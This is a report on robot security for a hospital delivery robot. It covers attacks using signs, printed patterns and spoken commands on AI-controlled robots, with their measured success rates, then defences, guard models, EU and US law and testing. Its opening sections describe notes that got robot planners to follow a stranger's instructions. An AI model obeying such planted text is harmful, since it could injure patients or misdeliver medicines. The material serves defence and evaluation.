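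Notes written to look like ordinary labels never worked. Notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had worded the order. The models' written reasoning helps explain why their results differed. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Qwen mentioned it in 24.2% and followed it in 20.7% of those, or about 5% of all trials. Qwen was safer partly because it overlooked the notes more often, but a robot with this tendency may also overlook real warnings.

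An attack does not need to contain words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a printed pattern that steers OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, towards a movement the attacker has chosen. On a standard set of tasks, the physical version succeeded 100% of the time when the attackers had full access to the model and 79.3% when they did not. A harmless patch scored 39.5% on the same measure, so without full access the pattern itself added about 40 percentage points. In a demonstration on one task, the pattern made a real Franka arm abandon its task and hold still, and the arm resumed when the researchers removed the pattern.

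VicOne's 2026 demonstration in Taiwan received more attention but is weaker evidence. The company had trained a robot dog to take a fighting pose when shown a picture of a boxer and to draw a heart with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher put a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw punches instead. This was a vendor demonstration on the vendor's own trained model, not a controlled study. iThome doesn't report the number of attempts. It also reports no comparison with a harmless flyer, so covering part of the picture may have contributed to the result.

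Most of the models in these experiments were well behind the best ones by late 2026. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a paper from Meta, says that earlier image attacks are much less effective at getting seriously harmful behaviour from leading commercial models, because the attacker usually needs the model to produce a long, exactly formatted command. This is only partly reassuring for robots, because a single word, such as "proceed", may be enough to make a robot do harm. The paper also presents a new attack.

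### Training the model to refuse, or warning it

Developers train most commercial AI models to refuse harmful requests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this training protects a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o, using 300 dangerous instructions and five attack methods. With no protection beyond this training, the harmful outcome occurred in 48% of cases.

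A cheaper measure is to tell the model in advance to ignore text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues compared such a warning with two other defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Same model checks the plan in a second call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software hides all text in the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

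None of the three defences reduced the models' success at ordinary sorting. But GPT-4o's 6.7% is an average over notes that differed greatly in how often they worked. With the warning in place, two of the 20 notes still worked every time when the user's order explicitly stated the sorting rule.

### Separating orders from observed text

Hiding all text stopped every hostile note, but a delivery robot needs to read signs such as "Ward 4" and "wet floor". Hiding text also would not reliably stop hostile patterns that contain no words. Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed any instructions it found in a picture. In an image-editing program, the filter blocked all the misleading text but also all the legitimate warnings.

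Their alternative uses three model calls. The first lists all text and symbols in the scene, the second judges whether they are helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. Across the image-editing and robot tests, misleading text succeeded only about 2.5% of the time, and most models kept more than 95% of the helpful warnings. In a small demonstration with a real robot arm, an unprotected model moved a toy despite a handwritten note about wet paint, while the protected one raised an alert.

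The defence also adds delay. If each call took 0.8 seconds (an invented figure), the example robot would travel 3.6 metres at full speed during three calls, compared with 1.2 metres during one. The defence was much weaker against an attacker who had full access to the model and altered the picture's pixels. These attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time in the image-editing program.

A more basic problem is that when the judging model labels a text as helpful, the system follows the text instead of the user's order, so one wrong label gives a stranger control. It would be safer if observed text could only restrict what the robot does. A "wet floor" sign could then make the robot slow down or stop, but a sign saying that the corridor is clear could not make it speed up.

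Even an instruction that only forbids something can misdirect a robot. One of the most effective notes in the sorting experiment forbade the correct basket, and the models chose another. If a sign blocks the example robot's route to Ward 4, the robot may take another approved route or ask a member of staff, but it must not deliver the medicines somewhere else. A prankster could still stop the robot with a false sign, but the hospital can tolerate that nuisance.

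### A second model that reviews plans

The second call in the sorting experiment reduced successful attacks by 85% to 100%, although the reviewer was the same model looking at the same picture and so had the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested separate guard models in the simulated household, along with RoboGuard, which relies on rules:

| Guard, checking the plan | Attacks it never reacted to | Harmful outcomes |
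|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 44% | 21% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 38% | 20% |
| EMBGuard, text and picture | 66% | 31% |
| RoboGuard | 82% | 24% |

Harmful outcomes are less common than missed attacks because the robot often fails to carry out a dangerous plan. The guards roughly halved the harm, but about one attack in five still succeeded. EMBGuard performed worse when it was given the camera picture as well as the text. Specially trained guard models like these two added a modest delay, while guards that use a general language model for their checks needed the most resources to run.

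Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. Their system, RuleGraph, divides an order into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans the rest. A reviewer then checks the plan against one safety rule at a time. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the reviewer never sees the explanation, so a persuasive excuse cannot influence the review. No attack succeeded on either of two test sets. On the harder set of 97 long orders, RuleGraph completed the legitimate part 83.5% of the time and failed on the other 16 orders.

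None of the 97 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), even if those orders were a fair sample of what attackers will try. RuleGraph also plans from a written description of the scene. If an attack on the camera causes that description to omit a person, the reviewer will approve a plan that hits them.

### Fixed rules that check each action

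Some checkers apply explicit rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduced RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate general safety rules into precise conditions for the current scene, then mechanically tests the plan against them. The translation can go wrong. In an example from Taheri and colleagues, RoboGuard approved a plan to leave an oven on with its door open, while another checker, SafePlan, refused the whole order, including a harmless request to put away an oven mitt.

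AgentSpec checks each action just before it runs. Purely rule-based checks like this add almost no delay, but under one attack method AgentSpec failed to react 83% of the time and reduced harmful outcomes only from 32% to 23%. It may also intervene after the robot has carried out part of a dangerous plan. Wang and colleagues aimed their attacks at the robot's planner, not at safety checks such as AgentSpec, so an attacker who studied those checks might succeed more often.

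Rules can still be useful on a delivery robot despite these results. A household robot can do harm in too many ways for anyone to write a rule against each, but the example robot has only a handful of actions, so its maker can list what is allowed and block the rest. For example, the medicine drawer would open only at the ward named in an authenticated job, and only after a nurse had presented a badge. The checker has to take these facts from the job list and the badge reader, because deceptive input could make the model's output place the robot at Ward 4 when it is somewhere else. These restrictions make the robot less flexible. If a nurse asks it to take a blanket to an unlisted room, it will refuse until somebody adds the job.

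### Why resisting most attacks is not enough

If a model follows 1% of hostile signs and the hospital's robots encounter such signs 300 times, the chance that the robots follow at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming each encounter is independent.

Real encounters are not independent, which can favour the attacker. A low average success rate may hide a few notes that work every time, as it did with GPT-4o. Someone who rents a robot of the same model can test many notes in private and bring only a successful one to the hospital. If all 200 robots run the same model, that note will probably work on most of them. The average success rate is therefore reasonable for comparing models, but it does not measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed at a hospital.

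Whether the remaining failures matter depends on what the model can do. A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable if the worst result is a tray of samples delivered to the wrong ward. But if the model can open the pharmacy or override the speed limit near a patient, a single failure can injure someone, and the model fails the minimum requirement however many attacks it resists. The remedy is to remove those powers so that even the model's worst output is tolerable.

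It is reasonable to expect robots to resist false signs and confident strangers better than people do. A poster might cause a robot to run into a patient, which a human porter would not do. The same trick could also work on all 200 robots in a fleet, whereas deceiving one porter does not deceive the rest.

Burbano and colleagues raise a harder objection to requiring authentication. Authentication works only where the people entitled to give instructions are known in advance, and on a public road a self-driving car may have to follow a stranger directing traffic around an accident. A ban on acting on strangers' permission could leave the car stuck. A hospital robot, by contrast, can wait for a member of staff, whom the hospital can identify.

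### The minimum for observed content and AI models

| Minimum requirement | Failure behind it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| No sign, picture, sound or overheard speech can grant permission; it can only make the robot slow down, stop, avoid something or ask | Signs that turned "stop" into "proceed" | Maker |
| Spoken orders need an authenticated user, but anyone nearby can tell the robot to stop | RoboPAIR and BadRobot | Maker; the hospital manages the accounts |
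| The model has no root access and can request only a fixed list of actions | The G1's voice agent | Maker |
| The model cannot change or override the safety limits | Patterns that steer a vision-language-action model | Maker |
| A check outside the model compares doors, drawers and destinations with an authenticated job | Attacks that the guard models missed | Maker; the hospital defines the jobs |
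| Deceiving one sensor cannot hide a person from the robot | False laser returns | Maker |

Refusal training, warnings and a second model that reviews plans are best practice. They make successful attacks rarer, but none has proved reliable enough to be the only safeguard against a robot harming a patient by following instructions on a stranger's poster.

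## What the law requires in Europe and the United States

A legal minimum protects both large hospitals, which can write safeguards into their contracts, and small ones, which usually have to take a robot as the maker sells it. The European Union bases its minimum on what a robot must be able to do, wherever the maker builds it, so it could forbid the sale of a new delivery robot because strangers can steer it. The United States has acted mainly on where robots come from, and could forbid the sale of even a secure robot if too many of its parts are foreign.

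Several of the European duties are very new or have yet to start:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected radio equipment has to protect networks and personal data, and guard against payment fraud |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers have to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 |
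| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies |

The new design rules mostly do not apply to a robot that reaches the market before the last two dates. A hospital that buys one in December 2026 should therefore ask for the same protections in its contract.

### Attacks in the Machinery Regulation

The 2006 directive required control systems to withstand outside influences but did not mention deliberate attacks. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the new regulation also requires them, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

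The wording does not require a maker to anticipate an attack that nobody could have imagined, but since UniPwn it would be hard to call the theft of a shared set-up key unforeseeable. The section does not protect against an intruder who only watches patients through the robot's cameras, because such spying creates no hazardous situation in the sense of a machinery law. A harmful update from the maker also seems to fall outside the wording, because the maker is not a third party.

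Section 1.1.9 deals with "corruption", meaning the alteration of software, data or the hardware that gives access to them. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental and intentional changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and to collect evidence when somebody changes that software or its settings.

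Under section 1.2.1, the log of such interventions and of new safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. If the example robot hit a patient, an investigator could use the log to check whether somebody had changed its braking software. But the log exists so that the maker can answer a reasoned request from a national authority. The hospital has no right to it under that section, so it should ask for access in the contract.

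Annex III also requires machines that travel by themselves to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. That person may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area around it, directly or through a camera. Remotely steering the example robot around a bed goes beyond these commands, so the maker would have to design it as a separate remote-control mode. The restriction improves security as well as safety, because someone who steals a supervisor's login gains only these few commands, provided that the robot itself rejects all others.

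The machine must also not operate when its supervisory function is inactive. Read strictly, this would require the example robot to stop whenever it lost Wi-Fi in a lift. But the regulation defines supervision as non-permanent, so a maker could argue that a short gap does not make the function inactive. The stopping rules discussed earlier do not require every robot to halt when a connection fails.

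A hospital that modifies a robot can take on the maker's duties without intending to. The European Union defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the hospital's technicians replaced the example robot's drawers with a tall cabinet, and the robot then needed a wider base to avoid tipping over, the hospital would probably become the legal manufacturer of the modified robot.

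### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost any product that connects to a device or network, and it protects data and networks as well as people. Manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. They must also consider the conditions of use, such as the surroundings and what needs protecting, and how long people will keep the product. For the example robot, the manufacturer would have to consider a public corridor, patients, medicines, shared logins and perhaps ten years of service.

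The maker then applies the technical requirements in the act's Annex I as far as the assessment makes them relevant. They are broad, but they would have reached many of the failures described in earlier sections:

| Requirement in Annex I | Case that it would probably have reached |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable flaws at the time of sale | Robots still on sale with the UniPwn flaws |
| Secure settings by default | The Vision 60's internal messages without authentication |
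| Protection against unauthorised access | DJI's cloud, which let one customer see thousands of robots |
| Protection of commands, programs and settings against tampering | The HOBOT window cleaner's unsigned updates |
| No more data than the product needs | A robot that sends its maker unnecessary data |
| Essential functions that survive an incident | A fleet that cannot move without the cloud |
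| Little harm to other devices and networks | An infected robot that attacks its neighbours |

Annex I lets the maker choose how to meet its requirements. For example, it requires protection against unauthorised access but not a separate key for each robot. The maker can also treat a requirement as irrelevant if it justifies this in its technical documents, which authorities can demand but a hospital generally cannot. The act also requires security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of the maker's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

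The maker's cloud is part of the product if the maker designed it, or had it designed, and the robot could not perform one of its functions without it. The European Union gives the remote control of smart home devices as an example. The example robot's fleet manager clearly qualifies, as does the server behind the porter's phone app. A website that only advertises the robot does not qualify, nor does a cloud service that the maker is not responsible for. If a hospital uses another company's software to manage its robots, it should find out who is responsible for that software. The act does not regulate the security of the maker's whole company network, although an intruder may well start there.

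This is a large improvement over rules that cover only the robot itself, because testing the robots alone might have missed the cloud flaws at SharkNinja, DJI and Pudu.

### Reporting exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Makers send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They must also tell affected users, so a hospital should make sure the maker knows whom to contact.

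The duty extends to products that were already on the market, but the 24-hour deadline does not apply when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. The flaw that SharkNinja took 141 days to repair would not have triggered the deadline, because there was no public evidence that criminals had used it. From December 2027 the act will also require makers to repair flaws "without delay", which is a less precise deadline.

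### When makers certify themselves

A CE mark on a robot is the manufacturer's own statement that the robot meets European rules, and in many cases no one outside the company has checked that claim.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess products in the categories listed in Part A of Annex I. Makers may assess products in the Part B categories themselves if they follow recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Most robots are in neither part, so their makers can certify them. The important exception is in Part A, which includes systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This applies both to software sold separately as a safety component and to systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the outside body assesses only that system.

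If the example robot brakes according to laser distances and fixed rules, its maker can certify it alone. If it relies on its camera model to recognise people before it brakes, the maker may need an outside body to certify it. The law's wording leaves open whether a model that learned everything at the factory and no longer changes counts as evolving, and the maker has an obvious reason to say it does not.

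The European Commission can add categories to the list. According to the European Union, it has to weigh the severity of possible harm, the number of people affected and foreseeable misuse, and it can put a category that poses a serious risk in Part A if methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Hospital robots and humanoids could arguably qualify. But much of the evidence the Commission has to consider concerns past harm, including at least four years of accident data, and four years without incidents would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare attack, such as the takeover of a fleet. The Commission may also use other relevant information, and should probably give published attacks considerable weight.

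The Cyber Resilience Act similarly sets stricter assessment rules for higher product categories. Makers of ordinary products can assess themselves. Makers of "important" products in class I can do so only if they follow recognised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Class II products need an outside assessment or a European certificate, and the strictest rules apply to "critical" products.

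A product's class depends on its core function. Smart door locks, baby monitors and alarm systems belong to the stricter class of "important" products. A robot vacuum is normally an ordinary product because its core function is cleaning, even if its camera shows as much of a home as a baby monitor does. A robot sold to patrol a house for burglars would probably be an important product. The example robot is probably an ordinary product too, so the hospital would have to rely on the maker's own claims about its security. An outside assessment helps only if the assessor runs the right tests, as DJI's certificates for the Romo showed.

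### Standards for robots and connected devices

European laws state goals, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. Standards are generally voluntary, but once the European Union's Official Journal lists one under a law, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

The European standards body CENELEC is writing EN 50742 to show how makers can meet the machinery rules on protection against corruption. The draft it circulated in 2025 gave makers the option of building on IEC 62443. A buyer should ask which edition a maker has used and whether the Official Journal has listed it, because a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

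ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, gained cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 edition, but they apply only where an attack could affect safety. For example, they cover an attack that changes an arm's speed limit, but not one that only copies its production data. The standard covers industrial robots and their cells, so a hospital should not accept it as proof that a delivery robot is secure in a public corridor.

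ETSI EN 303 645 is a baseline for consumer devices. It begins by banning universal default passwords and calling for software updates and a way to report flaws. The United Kingdom turned parts of it into law on 29 April 2024. Consumer devices sold there need passwords that are unique to each device or chosen by the user, an address for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for security updates. The maker chooses that period and can make it short. The British password rule excludes cryptographic keys, so it would probably not have prevented UniPwn.

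Humanoid robots lack an established safety standard of their own. In 2025 an ISO group was working on ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that actively balance, including legged robots. Until such a standard exists, a maker has to argue from general rules that its humanoid can sit or kneel safely when it loses power.

### The American listing of foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. It also keeps the Covered List of equipment that national security bodies consider an unacceptable risk. New equipment on this list cannot get approval. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list, except those that the Department of War has conditionally approved.

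The FCC had to act once the government's security agencies had made their determination. The agencies' reasons were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and that robots' network connections could let hostile parties watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the definition of a covered robot. Such a robot moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any docking station. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a connection of at least 200,000 bits per second in either direction, and software that controls navigation, movement, data collection or remote commands. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere and includes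 AI model weights.

A foreign-made version of the example robot meets every part of this definition. The exclusions cover road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots fixed in one place. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* calls robots arguably the broadest and most strategically important category that the FCC has listed in this way.

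Whether a robot counts as "foreign-produced" depends on a test from US government purchasing rules. A robot is not covered by the listing if its maker manufactures it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the total cost of its parts. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the threshold rises to 75% in 2029. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives 70% for that year, but Sidley cites the purchasing rule itself, and Crowell & Moring also gives 75%.

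Suppose an American-built robot has $10,000 of parts, including a foreign laser scanner and computer that together cost $2,800. Domestic parts make up 72% of the cost, so the robot passes the domestic-content test in 2028 and fails it in 2029, although its security has not changed. The same robot built in Germany or Japan from local parts fails in both years. The result also does not depend on where the robot was designed. Sidley notes that foreign design no longer disqualifies a product, although the Department of War asks where the design and software came from when it considers an exemption.

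Conditional approval is a poor substitute for a security test. The *Covered List Roundup* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that applicants must commit to moving production of the robot to the United States. Sidley adds that they must state how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. Applications close on 1 January 2028. Applicants must also answer questions about ownership and suppliers, which may be relevant to security, but a maker cannot win approval just by showing that strangers cannot control its robot.

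### The incidents behind the listing

The security agencies cited real flaws. K&L Gates describes three: access to thousands of home robots in early 2026, a takeover of Unitree robots in September 2025, and an April 2025 report of a possible built-in backdoor in foreign four-legged robots.

The first two are evidently the DJI Romo and UniPwn cases, though nobody publicly demonstrated live spying in the Romo case or spread from robot to robot in the UniPwn case. Both are reasons to take such flaws seriously, but neither shows that a foreign government exploited the flaws. Both involved missing checks that any maker could leave out.

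### What has changed since July, and what happens to older robots

The listing affects new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may continue to sell models that already have approval, and owners may keep using them. The listing also does not affect purchases by the federal government. Robots with known flaws can therefore remain on sale if the FCC approved them before 28 July 2026, but a new foreign model that fixes those flaws needs an exemption.

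FCC rules from December 2025 also restrict changes to approved equipment on the list. According to Sidley, these rules would have blocked even a minor security patch. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived them for software updates that keep robots working, including those that repair flaws. The waiver runs until at least 1 January 2029. If a hospital bought an already approved foreign robot in December 2026 and planned to use it for ten years, the waiver would be certain to allow updates for only about two of those years. The FCC may well extend it, since it extended similar waivers for drones and routers in May 2026, but the hospital cannot rely on that.

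This waiver does not cover hardware changes, and that could prevent some useful repairs. For example, a foreign maker would need special permission to move an approved robot's speed limit from the planning computer to a separate safety controller. The FCC gave its first permission for hardware changes to an approved robot in October. This appears to be the decision in Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026), which reports a one-year waiver. The stated reason was to avoid disrupting Intel's chip manufacturing for its customers, not the security of the robots.

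The FCC has also clarified which robots the listing covers. On 20 August, it said that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods in warehouses and factories, could be covered even if they follow fixed paths. It has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawnmowers are covered if they meet the definition. A related rule, in force since 13 October, bars approval of new devices that contain certain chips and similar parts from companies named on the Covered List. Within days, the FCC used the rule to keep two products with parts from a Huawei subsidiary off the market.

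### Four robots under three sets of rules

The European and American rules divide the same machines very differently:

| Robot | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | FCC listing, if a new foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factory arm | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Home vacuum | Excluded as a household appliance | Covered | Covered if it weighs over 4.4 pounds with its dock |
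| University research robot | Excluded if specially designed for temporary laboratory research | Covered if somebody sells it commercially | Covered if it is mobile and connected |
| Military quadruped | Excluded if specially designed for military or police use | Excluded if made only for defence or national security | Covered, but federal purchases are unaffected |

A robot arm without a tool or a particular job often counts as partly completed machinery, because it cannot yet perform a specific application. The integrator who adds a gripper and installs the arm in a production line becomes responsible for the whole machine, including the connections they add.

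Although the vacuum is excluded, European rules on radio equipment still apply to it, and the Cyber Resilience Act will cover its software and cloud services. Robot lawnmowers are different because the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, which had a similar exclusion, counts vacuum cleaners as household appliances but not electric gardening machines. That distinction seems sensible, since a hijacked mower's blades could injure someone.

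The same guide limits the research exclusion to machines that go out of use when a particular research project ends, so a humanoid that a laboratory buys for years of general research probably does not qualify. If a university builds its own robot and never supplies it to anyone, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, but the Machinery Regulation can, because its definition of a manufacturer includes those who build machines for their own use. In the United States, a pending FCC proposal would lower the limit on foreign robots that a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates.

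The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes a quadruped designed specially for police, but the Cyber Resilience Act excludes it only if its maker developed it exclusively for defence or national security. Purchase by a police force or army does not exempt an ordinary commercial robot from either law. The buyer of a robot like the Vision 60 should therefore ask which version is on offer and which rules the maker has applied to it.

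### The G1's reports to its maker's servers

In their 2025 paper on Unitree's G1 humanoid, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot sent data to remote servers about every five minutes without notifying its operator. The data included sensor readings and the state of the robot's internal programs. The G1 also sent unencrypted sound and video over the local network, but the finding about remote servers does not show that it sent continuous video of its surroundings to Unitree.

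Many makers collect such data to predict faults, and a hospital could find it useful to know that a battery is wearing out. The problem is that the operator did not know about the data collection and so could not refuse it. In a statement on 29 September 2025, Unitree promised security fixes in general terms, but it is unclear whether the fixes changed these transmissions.

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required sellers to tell buyers, before they sign a contract, what kind of data a connected product will generate and how much. European privacy law covers any personal data. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also limit data collection to what the product needs. In the United States, the FCC listing would block a new G1 model, but not an American robot that sent the same data every 300 seconds.

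### American technical rules and Chinese reporting rules

The United States has some technical requirements but no general federal security law for robots. Makers of connected medical devices must give regulators a plan for handling flaws and a list of software components. This rule covers surgical robots, but probably not robots that only carry medicines. California requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features, and one way to comply is to give each device a unique password. The FCC approved a voluntary security label for consumer products in 2024.

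A pending FCC proposal would add inventories of hardware and software components. These inventories would help owners find robots with a flawed component, but the proposal would still not require the maker to repair them.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Critics fear that this gives the Chinese state early knowledge of unrepaired flaws, which its intelligence services could use. The European reports carry some of the same risk, because public bodies also learn about flaws before a repair is ready, but these reports are limited to flaws that attackers already know. China's intelligence law of 2017 also requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so even an honest and competent Chinese maker might receive an order that it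 could not refuse.

### Whether to ban robots by origin

A test before deployment examines only the software installed at the time. If a maker releases six updates a year for ten years, the hospital will install up to 60 later versions, all with valid signatures. The maker could use any of them to collect pictures or disable the robots, and even an honest maker might do so under orders from its government. No test can rule this out in advance, and Europe's technical rules mainly assume that the maker wants to protect its customers. Replacing a fleet during a crisis would be slow, so there is also a case for acting before the robots become common. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* supports the listing, makes a similar comparison with foreign telecoms equipment, and openly welcomes the protected market for American makers.

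This argument justifies controlling who can send software to robots, but the American test measures the cost of parts. The listing would not cover a robot that a company designed in China and updated from there, if the company built it in the United States from mostly American parts. A robot from a Danish company with no Chinese links would still need an exemption. The American rule for connected cars fits the argument better because, as Sidley explains, it depends on links to China or Russia and phases in its bans by model year. Cars and delivery robots pose much the same problem, since both move among people and receive commands from servers.

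American-made robots have the same kinds of flaw. Strangers could control robots made by Aethon and Ghost Robotics, both American companies. A criminal who attacks a robot has no reason to care who made it. If American makers face less competition, they may have less reason to improve their security, although a larger market could give them the money to do so.

Both supporters and opponents of the robot listing have interests at stake. The FCC collected praise for it from domestic industry groups and advocates of American manufacturing, some of whom stand to gain from it. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings will cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion with the proposed rules. Project DISCO cites an estimate of about $4.4 billion from CCIA's research centre. These figures cover a group of products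 that includes routers, so they do not show the cost of the robot listing alone. CCIA argues more persuasively that a device from a close ally does not pose the same risk as one from a rival.

Banning robots by country of origin is reasonable in places that a foreign intelligence service might target, such as a military base or a power station, if the ban takes into account who controls the software and the cloud. The European Union allows its member states to restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons, and it lets any buyer demand more security than the law requires. An ordinary hospital is more likely to be attacked by criminals, pranksters or former employees, whom a ban does nothing to stop.

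Wherever the robot comes from, a hospital can rely less on the maker's good faith by blocking outgoing data it has not approved, trying each update on one robot before installing it on the others, and insisting on safety limits that no remote update can change. An American hospital needs to put all of this in its contract. A European hospital will get some of it by law from 2027, but will still usually have to check the maker's claims itself.

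## Testing before deployment and deciding whether to deploy

To check a maker's claims, a hospital needs evidence suited to each minimum requirement. One comparison can show that two robots share a key, but it takes many trials in a real corridor to show that a robot stops safely when its connection fails.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

The maker's declaration is the easiest evidence to obtain. It is most useful if the maker signs it, answers each requirement separately and names the software version, because the hospital can then hold the maker to it. But a maker can sincerely declare a robot secure simply because nobody has looked for its flaws.

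In a design review, an engineer from outside the development team reads the robot's plans, its list of connections and sometimes its source code. This is the best way to check features that are hard to test from outside, such as the safety controller having its own wires to the wheel counters. But a debug port left open by mistake at the factory will not appear in the plans. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that a safety evaluation typically combines a review of documents or source code with practical tests.

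Automated scanning is quick enough to repeat after every update. *CERTIoT-6G* (2026), a paper on continuous certification, describes a tool called COPSEC that probes connected devices from the network gateway and compares the results with standards such as ETSI EN 303 645. Scanners are good at finding open ports and unencrypted messages but poor at finding missing ownership checks. For example, a scan of the DJI Romo's encrypted traffic could have found no problem despite the flaw in DJI's servers. A tool at the gateway also misses traffic sent over Bluetooth or a mobile modem.

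Hired testers can combine several small faults and try attacks that no checklist includes. The robot fails if they break in, but how much an unsuccessful attempt shows about its security depends on the testers' skill, their time and what they had permission to attack. The makers' clouds limited what Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could safely test, and a hospital's testers will face the same restriction unless the maker agrees in writing and supplies test accounts.

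In a site trial, staff run the robot through the building, cut its connection and send it a false command using the maker's test tool. This can reveal that the robot takes longer to stop on a polished floor, or that its alarm goes to an office that is empty at night. Memmesheimer and colleagues spent three years evaluating robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. At the public sites they could not control the network quality or the number of visitors, so they recorded both. A hospital should also record both, and should cut the connection on purpose.

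They excluded security from their trials, which are therefore a better model for testing safety than for testing security. They also warn that most standard objects for testing person detection come from industry, where the people are healthy adults who know about the machine. A hospital should add objects that represent a child, a wheelchair and a patient with a drip stand, and keep real patients away until the robot has passed.

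### Testing the model and testing the installation

The maker can test some requirements once, and the result applies to every robot of the same model and software version. These include signed updates, separate keys and speed limits that no network message can change. Other requirements depend on the building, so the maker's laboratory tests cannot show that a hospital has met them. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Requirements*, part of the instructions for its robot arms, tells customers to use a secure network, block incoming connections from neighbouring networks, restrict outgoing ones, replace the default password and turn off unused services. Customers must then verify that the set-up is secure.

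Most of the robot certificates announced in 2025 and 2026 cover something narrower than a robot at work:

- ANYbotics (2026), which makes four-legged inspection robots, has an ISO 27001 certificate for the way the company manages information security.
- Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate* covers the process by which its parent company develops products.
- KUKA (2026) has a certificate for a product, its new operating system and controller, at level 2 of IEC 62443. It says it was the first robot maker to get one. Techman Robot (2026) followed in October, after independent tests by the inspection company DEKRA.
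- Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that a humanoid called Mornine passed two parts of EN 18031, the European standard for the security of radio equipment.
- UL Solutions (2026) certified a shelf-scanning shop robot for use around the public, but for safety.

The product certificates are the most useful to a buyer, though even they do not show that a customer has changed the password. How the assessor worked also matters. SGS's *DOBOT's CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218-1:2025 Cybersecurity Compliance* (2026) lists threat analysis, logins, communications, ports and updates among the things the testing company assessed on a robot arm. SGS also helped DOBOT improve the design, which probably made the arm more secure but meant that SGS was partly judging its own advice.

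Standards for humanoids are at an earlier stage. 김 (2026), in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*, reports that South Korean bodies have begun drafting guidelines and test criteria for humanoid safety and performance, which they will refine with tests on real robots. The government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, so the criteria may be ready only shortly before the robots are distributed.

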